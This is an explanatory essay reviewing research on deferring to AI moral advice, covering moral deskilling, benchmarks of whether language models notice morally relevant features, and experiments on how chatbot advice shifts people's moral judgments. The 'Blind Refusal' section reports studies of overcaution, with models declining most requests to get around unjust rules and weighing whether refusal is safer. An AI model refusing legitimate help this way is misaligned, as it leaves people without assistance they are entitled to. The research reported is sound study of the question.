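Suppose the app simply tells Mara what to do. She can let its answer replace her own reasons, or she can add it to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines this choice for expert fields such as medicine and finance. Lange calls the policy of replacement AI Preemptionism and defends a version of the alternative, in which the user treats the system's output as one more reason to weigh with those she already has.

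The case for replacing a person's judgment with an AI system's rests on track records. Suppose Mara answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the system will be right on 19 of those and Mara on 4. If she always adopts its answer, she will be right 95 times. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only about 87 or 88 times. Keeping her own answers makes her less accurate unless she can tell which four of them are right.

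A user sometimes has good reason not to defer to a system's moral answer. The system's record comes from questions where it had the relevant facts, and in her case it may not know, for example, that someone spoke in confidence. Lange therefore says that a user should withhold or reconsider her deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system was validated, if there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise, Lange says, she should defer.

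That last instruction brings Lange's view closer to replacement than his talk of contributory reasons suggests, since in most cases the user will adopt the answer. But she still has to keep checking for the exceptions, which Lange thinks guards against several dangers of replacement. People may assume that a successful system is infallible and has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons of her own if the diagnosis turns out to be doubtful.

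The argument from track records is also much weaker in ethics than in medicine, because nobody has a set of confirmed moral answers to check an adviser against. Howell could stipulate that his app is reliable, but Mara would have to judge whether a real app is, partly by asking whether its answers make sense to her.

A person can be given a moral answer without the reasons behind it and still reason for themselves. If a colleague tells Mara that leaving out the deadlines would be dishonest, she can take that opinion on trust and still weigh it alongside her other reasons. The colleague's answer then supports her judgment, and would bypass it only if she stopped thinking once she had the answer.

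### The deskilling argument

One bypassed judgment may cost Mara very little. Vallor's worry about moral deskilling concerns what happens if it becomes a habit. Her argument has three premises:

1. People need practice to acquire and keep moral skill.
2. Delegating moral decisions to machines takes away that practice.
3. Other skills that people gain in the process don't make up for the loss.

If all three are true, widespread delegation would leave people worse off in a way that nothing else they learned could repair.

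Landes and colleagues support the premise about practice with a comparison to satellite navigation. They say that drivers who follow an app learn their way around an unfamiliar place less well, and they cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot on the loss of navigation skills. That study tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime. This fits the premise, but 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't assign drivers to use or avoid navigation.

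The comparison also covers both failing to develop a skill and losing one. One driver follows the app through a new city and never learns the city, while another used to find her way and no longer can. A new manager who asks an app about every reference is like the first driver, and Mara, with years of experience, would be like the second. It is easier to believe that the new manager will fail to develop the skill than that Mara will lose hers.

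Practice also teaches navigation better than it teaches morality, because a driver soon notices a wrong turn, but Mara may never find out that a reference was unfair. Some of the practice that machines would take away was doing people no good, as with Murdoch's M.

Whether delegation removes practice depends on what people delegate. Green compares moral skill to flying. He says autopilots could handle a whole flight, but pilots use them for the uneventful parts and do the take-off and landing themselves, because those need the most skill. People who consult a moral adviser are likely to do the opposite. They don't need advice on easy cases, such as whether to steal from a colleague, so they will ask about the hard ones, which would have taught them the most. But much of moral life never becomes a question that anyone could type in. Mara will still practise whenever she chooses a tone of voice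 or notices that somebody has gone quiet. Asking can also be practice, as it is for Sliwa's trainee with the X-rays, if the person compares the answer with her own and tries to see why they differ.

The premise that nothing makes up for losing moral skill is partly a claim about value. Landes and colleagues argue that map reading is useful only as a means, so a driver can exchange it for skill with a phone, but that moral skill is valuable in itself and no gain in cooking or driving could replace it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason. Losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable, and people may use them for reasoning, writing and judgment all at once. Someone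 who loses those abilities is also less able to tell when the model is wrong.

This practical reason would mostly disappear if the adviser were as reliable as Google Morals, leaving only the claim about intrinsic value. But protecting Mara's skill would not be worth a patient's life. Sliwa says that what ultimately matters "is that we do the right thing", and she compares worrying about moral credit to wondering whether a weak swimmer deserved full credit for calling someone else to save a child. Losing moral skill may still be a real loss that nothing replaces, but people may sometimes have to accept it for the sake of those their decisions affect.

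### The evidence for moral deskilling

There is little direct evidence that delegation causes such a loss. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were specifically about AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The work it found on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual and narrative, with a smaller number of systematic reviews. It mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, whose modest result was consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work.

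Even though Žnidarič and colleagues were looking only for harms, they found much argument about this one and little measurement of it. Their searches ended in August 2025, and AI research is moving quickly, so that balance may already be shifting.

The evidence on learning is better, and it suggests that the effect of AI depends heavily on how people use it. Žnidarič and colleagues describe a large meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved students' learning overall, but tended to help less when students used it for a long time or let it replace their own thinking. Other studies they cite found that AI users did better at their tasks but overestimated their own competence. If moral judgment works similarly, Mara's references could improve every year while her ability to write one unaided declined, without her or Tom noticing. To detect this, researchers would have to test people's moral judgment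 without the adviser, before and after months of using it, and compare them with people who had never had one.

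## Whether AI systems notice what matters morally

A real version of Google Morals wouldn't help Mara much if it overlooked the same things she does. Until a few years ago, no computer program could read about Tom's reference and pick out what mattered, for much the same reason that principles can't be applied without judgment.

### Programming a principle

Researchers first tried to build ethics into machines from the top down, by writing a moral theory into the program. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) describes one of the first such efforts, in which Thomas Powers examined how a machine might work within Kant's ethics. A program can check a maxim for contradictions once somebody has written it in a form the program can process. But Mara had two honest descriptions of the same letter, and the verdict depended on which one she tested, so whoever entered the maxim would have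 made the moral judgment by choosing between them.

Other researchers worked from the bottom up, hoping a machine could acquire moral sensibilities through something like a child's upbringing. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls thinking that most of this work was a waste of time. He mentions proposals to translate the categorical imperative into programming languages and to train systems on people's verdicts about trolley problems. He writes that the systems of the time had nothing like the perception that even basic moral skill requires.

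Large language models changed this. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Nobody has to define "confidence" for it, and it can turn a rambling account of Tom's reference into a maxim. Sanwoolu, who draws on Vaccarino Bremner and Dunn, argues that transformers, the kind of network behind these models, are a functional equivalent of practical judgment because they can form maxims that include the morally salient facts. This may be true of some transformers, but a badly trained one has the same design, so only tests can show how well a given model forms such maxims.

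### Rules and judgment in developers' instructions

Developers now describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. The company grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. But rules can't cover every situation, and a model may learn the wrong lesson from one. Anthropic gives the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might come to treat protecting itself as more important than the person's needs.

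The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Claude should keep to these even if it can't immediately answer an argument against them. Hare gave a similar reason for having simple principles, which is that people in trouble can "cook" their reasoning. A clever user could likewise easily manipulate the reasoning of a model that reconsidered everything.

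OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, puts more weight on an order of authority. No instruction can override its highest-level rules, but users and businesses that build products on the model can override its defaults. OpenAI explains that broad goals such as being helpful and preventing harm can conflict, so a model needs more specific guidance. The model still has to use judgment to work out what people mean by their instructions as well as what they literally wrote.

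Lazar describes OpenAI's approach as more "juridical" and Anthropic's as closer to open-ended moral reasoning. He thinks that any set of prescriptions for AI agents will be incomplete, ambiguous and dependent on interpretation, as the regress argument would suggest. He is not a neutral observer, since he co-authored five of the studies discussed below and OpenAI has funded some of his research. But his claim about prescriptions applies to both companies, and both need a model that can tell when its instructions apply.

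### Performance and competence

A model can give an acceptable answer without responding to the facts that make it acceptable. In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Hills's third shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because somebody told him to, performs well in this sense without being competent.

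Competence matters in practice because it is better evidence of what a model will do next. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Models' training data includes most of the moral tests people have devised and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new, adversarial questions, such as one about a very unusual case of artificial insemination within a family.

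They also want researchers to vary each question. Some changes should alter the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Other changes should make no difference, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday. Models have sometimes failed much simpler checks, giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it came with multiple-choice options.

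Some philosophers would say that moral competence requires more than this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current models don't have it. No test of a model's answers could change that conclusion. The weaker sense of the word is more useful for deciding whether Mara should listen to a model, since a colleague who didn't care about Tom could still notice that his secret was at stake.

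### Cases with the salient features already picked out

Most tests of moral competence in language models have not checked whether the models notice what matters morally. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated this competence. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people often disagree about such cases. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all used cases that highlighted the morally relevant features, and the survey found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information to search. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) adds that benchmarks mostly check whether models reproduce human values, and rarely whether they apply moral principles correctly to particular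 cases.

It is hard to write a test case without highlighting what matters. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses loaded verbs such as "steal", and ends by asking what to do. Readers also assume that whatever the writer mentions matters. Telling Mara's story in four sentences highlights the relevant facts in the same way. In her office, Tom's remark about his father would be one from last winter among hundreds of emails and conversations, and nobody would have placed it next to the employer's form.

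Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test noticing directly. They took twelve cases from published datasets and asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. Four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks.

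The second experiment used twelve new cases with less morally loaded language and some irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking out what mattered, and none did better. In the later steps, giving reasons and drawing conclusions, the models did not differ significantly from lay people. Moral philosophers also took part and did no better than lay people on any of these steps.

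The differences were modest. By the study's estimates, the best model in the first experiment would win about 58% of its comparisons with lay people on identifying features, and the worst in the second would win about 41%. The drop between experiments may not be due to the irrelevant details, because the two experiments used different cases, and the models might have seen the first set during training. Most of the raters also came from North America in the first experiment and from Britain in the second. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

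### Whether distractions change what a model lists

Later experiments on distraction produced conflicting results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Shaw and colleagues found irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same distracting texts and found that they hardly changed the moral content of what models noticed.

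Their test, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 short cases and avoids the problem of deciding which answers are correct. It works like this:

1. A model reads a case and lists its morally relevant features.
2. It reads the case again with distracting material added, which may be an emotional or neutral story, a lot of irrelevant detail, or an unrelated chat.
3. A second program converts each listed feature into a long string of numbers, in such a way that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
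4. For each feature on one list, the researchers find the closest match on the other and average the scores. A score of 1 means that the two strings of numbers point in exactly the same direction.

If the distractions don't matter morally, a sensitive model should produce much the same list with or without them. To find out what a low score looks like, the researchers also compared each model's lists for unrelated cases. Those scores, which they call floors, ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. For all eight models, the lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. A much smaller and weaker model scored close to its floor under several kinds of distraction, so the test can detect at least some failures.

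The number of features changed significantly in most conditions. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but they admit their measure may be too coarse to detect a real moral change.

An average score can hide a missing feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Mara's case, and after a distraction it repeats nine of them closely, scoring 0.85 on each, but omits the ambulance patients. If the nearest match for the missing feature scores 0.60, the average falls only from 0.85 to 0.825, still far above the floor, even though the model has missed what may be the most important fact in the case. Zhu and Lazar, who use the same kind of measure elsewhere, warn that it isn't sensitive to moral differences and that two phrases can score high and still differ in detail.

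Answers can also be stable without being correct, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. A prejudiced manager can be very consistent, and a model that answered every case with "consider everyone's wellbeing, rights and trust" would be perfectly stable without identifying what matters in any of them.

The cases may also have been too easy. The researchers started with more than 4,000 cases written by a language model and kept those whose vocabulary signalled the moral theme most clearly. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier experiment, which removed loaded words. Finding a clearly worded moral problem among irrelevant details is a real ability, but Mara had difficulty because no wording in the employer's form signalled a moral problem.

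By asking for the morally relevant features, the instructions also reveal to the model that there are some. Blum's John could probably have passed a test like that. He missed the discomfort of the woman with the shopping bags because nobody asked him about the scene. If someone on the subway had handed him a written description of her and asked what mattered morally, he would have mentioned her discomfort.

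Lazar writes that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may not discriminate well enough. He has also argued that anyone who boils a real situation down to a few hundred words has already done most of the noticing. Video leaves more of the noticing to the model, and models fell far short of people in *EgoNormia*, a test that uses frames from first-person video. Lazar's group found many of that test's multiple-choice questions ambiguous and labelled 190 clips itself, but he says the group can't yet draw firm conclusions about how well models do.

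### Marking the reasoning

A complete list of features can still be no help in deciding, so *MoReBench* graded the whole of a model's reasoning. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 cases, at least 20 for each, and another language model checked which criteria each piece of reasoning met. On average, models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing them logically. In a case about using AI for mental health support, one model overlooked the patients, much as Mara had overlooked others when she thought only about Tom and his new employer.

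Skill at mathematics and coding did not predict these scores. In a separate part of the test, models had to reason within a given moral theory. They did best with Kantian ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, at about 65%, and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics, at 58%. One would expect this gap if a theory with a formula is easier to imitate than one that relies on perception, but *MoReBench* suggests more ordinary explanations, such as how often each theory appears in academic writing.

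A score of 53% is close to what some philosophers achieved. Their analyses of thirty cases, each about 500 words long and meant to be high quality, averaged roughly 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nobody can mention everything in an analysis of that length, and a good adviser would not try to.

Zhu and Lazar instead asked seven models to write marking criteria for 100 of the cases, as the philosophers had done, and checked how many of the philosophers' points the models included.

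| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's own criteria | Score for the model's written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B (small) | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (small) | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of what experts consider relevant, and that earlier tests failed to show this. The small models' results make this harder to interpret, because two of them did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing criteria but produced far weaker analyses. Either noticing what matters takes very little capability, or a model can cover most of the experts' points without much discernment by writing a long list of criteria. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because many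 moral cases involve honesty, harm, consent and trust, and a list that includes all of these will usually match something the experts considered relevant.

Among the points that only one side raised, models contributed more than twice as many as the philosophers did, but nearly half of the models' points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Philosophers more often supplied particular consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution, which are closer to what Mara needed.

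Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by *MoReBench*'s own standards. After two language models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were unfair because they combined several demands. But general criteria are easier to meet by luck. A model can "consider third parties" with a stock sentence, but it has to understand Mara's case to mention someone who phones for an ambulance while Tom is on duty. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail in a messier setting where it has to work out for itself what matters.

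All these tests cover one case at a time, so they can miss problems that appear only when cases are compared. Mara's treatment of Lena, for example, looked fair until she compared it with Tom's. Lazar describes a test of whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another. If a model prefers saving ten people to saving five, it should choose saving ten over any third option at least as often as it chooses saving five over that option. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this kind of coherence, and a model without the later stages of training scored 10%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) applies a related test of whether a model that ranks one value above a second, and the second above a third, also ranks the first above the third.

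### Refusing to help people around bad rules

Models have to judge rules as well as cases. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests with the help of a language model. In most of them, a user wants to get around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience, because the authority behind it is illegitimate, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. One user, for example, is a journalist under an authoritarian censor. A smaller control group of requests concerns fair rules.

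Across 18 versions of models from seven families, the models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. They sometimes offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer, which the study counted as declining. The figure was still 59.6% excluding requests that called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. The models distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent, since they helped with only 4.2% of the control requests.

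A model that either refuses or grants every such request lacks what Aristotle called equity. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests about bad rules and a third of those about fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with about one in ten of the requests about bad rules, and Lazar suspects the Model Spec is the cause. Claude and Gemini were best at distinguishing the two kinds of request, though neither did so reliably.

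"Blind" doesn't quite describe many of these refusals, because in more than half of them the model considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed before declining, according to the AI judge that classified the responses. Human reviewers found that the judge credited models with this too often, so the true share is probably lower. Still, some models discuss a rule's flaws sensibly and then refuse as if they hadn't.

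But the clerk may have a reason. A model gets only one side of the story, and people who want to escape a fair rule also call it unfair. Mara's employer could ask for help getting around a "pointless" privacy policy to read Tom's medical file. A company whose model talks to millions of strangers might do less harm with a firm rule than with case-by-case judgment, which is the same argument Hooker makes for rules. Pattison and colleagues tried to address this worry by keeping only cases where any reasonable observer would see the injustice at once. This makes refusals in those cases harder to defend, but a model in use has no such filter for separating true stories from false ones.

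### Whether only people can judge

The regress argument left open who or what could supply the judgment that rules need, and these results count against the claim that only human beings can supply any of it. Nobody gave the models a rule for finding the salient features of each case, yet on written cases they often find as many as lay people do, and sometimes more. The models learned from what people have written, but this does not show that they only imitate it, since people also learn from other people which facts matter. The test for both is whether they can apply what they learned to new situations, and recent models mostly can on cases written for that purpose.

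There is much less evidence for situations that nobody has described in advance. All of these tests also measure what a model writes, not what it does while carrying out a task. Lazar separates analytical competence (recognizing and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). A person can be good at either one and bad at the other. He is optimistic that developers can get from analytical to practical competence, but calls this a bet. Snoswell and colleagues note that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, and Kilov and colleagues say that their results on MORPH-1K don't show how a model would act in practice.

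Lazar suggests a better test of noticing. Researchers could take records of AI agents doing real work, have people identify the morally relevant events in them, and see whether a model finds those events unaided. Mara's office could try a small version by giving its software the employer's form and all of Tom's correspondence, asking only for a draft reply, and seeing whether the software flags the message about his father.

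## What AI moral advice does to the people who receive it

If the software flags the message about Tom's father, Mara might ask it what to write, and it would probably tell her. Researchers have run several experiments on how such answers affect people's moral judgments, and Anthropic has examined more than a million real conversations for signs that users let its model judge for them.

### Talking to a model that has a principle

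In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models that argue consistently for one kind of morality. They instructed one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reason from utilitarian principles and another to reason from deontological ones. Deontological principles hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to better results.

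In the first experiment, 124 people judged the same 20 dilemmas three times. The first time, they worked alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, before answering. These discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

A single dilemma can't show what moves a person. Someone who refuses to kill one stranger to save five may be strongly opposed to killing, or may not care much about how many people die. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method called process dissociation, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about the better result overall, so the two moralities disagree. These are the incongruent dilemmas. The other half are congruent. They describe similar harms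 that achieve less, so both moralities reject them. The method then calculates two scores:

1. The utilitarian score, U, is the share of congruent harms the person rejects minus the share of incongruent harms she rejects. It measures how much her answers depend on whether the harm is worthwhile.
2. The deontological score, D, is the share of incongruent harms she rejects divided by (1 − U). It measures how often she rejects harm when her answer doesn't depend on the results.

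Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten congruent harms and five of the ten incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. After talking to the utilitarian model, she still rejects nine congruent harms but only three incongruent ones. Her U is now 0.6, and her D is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Under this method, most of the change counts as greater concern for results, and little of it as weaker opposition to harm. If someone's answers follow the results perfectly, U is 1 and the formula for D divides by zero, so the researchers had to exclude such people.

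The table gives the average scores in standardized form, so that one point is roughly one standard deviation.

| Model | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

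Each model raised the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, so the average person in one group scored higher than about four in five people in the other. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, still considerable for one session with a chatbot.

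The first experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without a model, so it can't show how much people's judgments would have changed anyway. Random assignment still makes the difference between the groups convincing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian views last longer, because only the drop in deontological scores was statistically significant. But the two drops, 0.23 and 0.16 points, differ too little to support much of a conclusion.

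### Effects on policy views

In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues added a control group that used no model, and divided 274 Americans among this group and the two models. Compared with the control group, people who used the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. People who used the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination.

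Everyone then rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns, and the torture of terrorists. None of the conversations had been about these policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological model, by strengthening people's deontological inclination, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and lowered their agreement with 10 of them. The estimated effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy.

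Lyu and colleagues explain this by saying that people who think in deontological terms are wary of taking part in something wrong. Each policy was new, so rejecting it was a way to avoid complicity. This may be right, but it doesn't suggest much moral learning. Someone who had come to understand duties and rights better would presumably distinguish between a policy that permits torture and one that protects a patient's choices, whereas these people seem to have become more cautious about everything.

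The policy result is also weaker evidence than the shift in moral inclinations. The researchers assigned the models at random but could not assign people's inclinations, so the link between a person's inclination and her view of a policy is a correlation, and something else about her may explain both. The groups' overall policy ratings may also hardly differ despite an estimated effect through one inclination, because other effects may cancel it out.

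### Whether lasting change shows reflection

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the models' arguments, because the effects were still there after two weeks. That is evidence against the idea that people were only being polite to the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they had thought the arguments through, since people also remember advertising slogans for years.

The follow-up also used the same 20 dilemmas, so a person who had decided with the model's help that pushing the stranger was wrong could simply remember her answer. Alison Hills's account of moral understanding suggests that a better test is whether people can reach the right conclusion in a similar case and explain it. Researchers could give people new dilemmas two weeks later, ask for their reasons, and see whether they could answer the best objection.

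Two groups of similar people moved towards opposite moral views because they were randomly assigned to different models. Both groups may have learned something, since there are real reasons on each side of these dilemmas, but each group heard a case for only one side. If Mara discussed references all afternoon with a model whose advice was based only on consequences, she might become better at thinking about ambulance patients and worse at thinking about Tom's confidence, and she would probably experience both changes as insight.

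### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

An experiment can separate reflection from deference more directly by changing the reasons and keeping the recommendation the same. Advice without reasons should persuade people less if they weigh reasons, but just as much if they defer.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran this test with 663 people in Britain. Each person answered an everyday dilemma by moving a slider along a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. In one dilemma, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave them sensible advice on other problems. After that, the chatbot recommended the selfish option in their original dilemma, and they answered it again.

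The recommendation came in three versions. The first gave plausible reasons, such as that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle would understand. The second gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to fill the space. The third gave absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with no reasons. Across those two groups, people moved about eight points towards the selfish option. Advice with absurd reasons backfired, and people moved about seven points towards the generous option. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

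Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong. They compare this to how people check a routine email drafted by a model, just carefully enough to see that it won't embarrass them. While the Landes paper was under revision, Krügel and colleagues published a similar finding that, in a life-and-death dilemma, adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice made it no more persuasive.

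An earlier experiment in the same paper makes this more worrying. AdviceAI first gave useless answers to half of the 490 participants. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this adviser far lower than the version that gave sensible answers, yet its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much. That would be reasonable if they were weighing its arguments, since an unreliable adviser can still make a good argument. But if they were deferring to it, they ignored its record, and the best case for deferring to an AI system depends on its record.

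The result about reasons calls for caution, first because the "good" reasons may not have been very good. In another of the team's experiments, readers rated the quality of selfish advice from the same set at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for generous advice. The reasons were also easy to guess. People who got a bare recommendation could have worked out for themselves why $300 is better than $200, and weighed that. A harder test would use a consideration that people tend to miss, as Mara missed the patients.

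However, people who saw the good reasons were more likely to say the advice raised something new and made them rethink. Their answers still moved no further than those of people who saw no reasons. This result fits deference better than reflection, though one experiment with two dilemmas and only selfish advice can't settle how people usually treat moral advice.

### The same advice from a person

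Several researchers have asked whether people follow moral advice less when they believe it comes from a machine. Landes and colleagues showed 189 people ChatGPT's advice on six everyday dilemmas and said that it came either from ChatGPT or from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and the stated source made no significant difference.

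*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, reports four studies with the same general result. In the first, 1,168 participants, mostly students, read dilemmas with deontological advice, utilitarian advice or no advice. They chose the recommended option 54.8% of the time when the advice was attributed to an AI system and 54.1% when it was attributed to a human expert.

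The advice had less influence than those percentages suggest. It recommended one of the options at random, so someone who ignored it would still have agreed with it about half the time. The percentages also average over two kinds of advice with different effects. Deontological advice from the AI system multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%, while utilitarian advice had little effect.

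This doesn't fully agree with the results of Lyu and colleagues, whose utilitarian model was at least as persuasive as the deontological one. The difference may be because Lyu's participants could raise objections in a conversation, whereas Wolff's read a few sentences.

In Wolff's other studies, both selfish and generous advice influenced people's choices in everyday dilemmas. When an AI adviser and a human one disagreed, people chose according to what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for the human. People who had already decided often changed their minds when the advice disagreed with them. In the first study, advice also made the hardest dilemmas seem easier and left people feeling less responsible in some of the milder ones.

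In all these comparisons, a model wrote even the advice attributed to a person. They show that labeling advice as human or AI makes little difference, but they don't test whether a chatbot is as persuasive as a wise friend who knows Mara and can hear that she is upset.

### Three months with a robot

In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months working on simulated command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a lifelike face for 41 of the cadets and a human for the other 21. At the end, each cadet answered a dilemma about a war, choosing among five options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

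The assistant then recommended in writing that the cadets minimize total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answers: 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Next, the same assistant recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

*Robots in the moral loop* calls this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after a temporary influence. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. But the second recommendation also pointed towards the view most cadets had held at first, so a cadet who recovered his own judgment and one who obeyed twice would give much the same answers. Cadets who simply went back to their own values should have stopped at their first answer, yet nearly a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians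 than they had been before any advice, and only one ended up less so. This suggests at least some obedience.

On a charitable reading, the second recommendation reminded the cadets of something important. Several wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't, which is a reason rather than a sign of obedience. About half of the cadets ignored the first recommendation.

The study can't show what the three months contributed, because the researchers tested moral advice only once, at the end. It also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice. With only 21 cadets in the group with a human adviser, it could have missed a real difference between human and robot advisers.

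### Why people follow advice they say they distrust

People say that they don't trust machines on moral questions. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, and that they distrust utilitarian advisers. According to Landes and colleagues, including Everett, the two also found that people rate a human adviser as more trustworthy than an artificial one when both give identical advice. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." In the experiment with the philosopher's name, people rated him as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous, but they were no more likely to follow his advice.

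Trustworthiness ratings and slider movements differ partly because people rate the adviser in general but move the slider in response to one piece of advice. If Mara sees why a colleague is right to tell her to phone Tom, she can agree with him without contradicting her low opinion of his morals.

People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, and those who believe they ignored advice have no reason to correct for it. Landes and colleagues asked participants in the laptop experiment whether they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI had said. Those who had read good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons agreed about equally, even though the advice had pushed them in different directions. Wolff's review of earlier research describes experiments in which people underestimated how much ChatGPT had swayed them.

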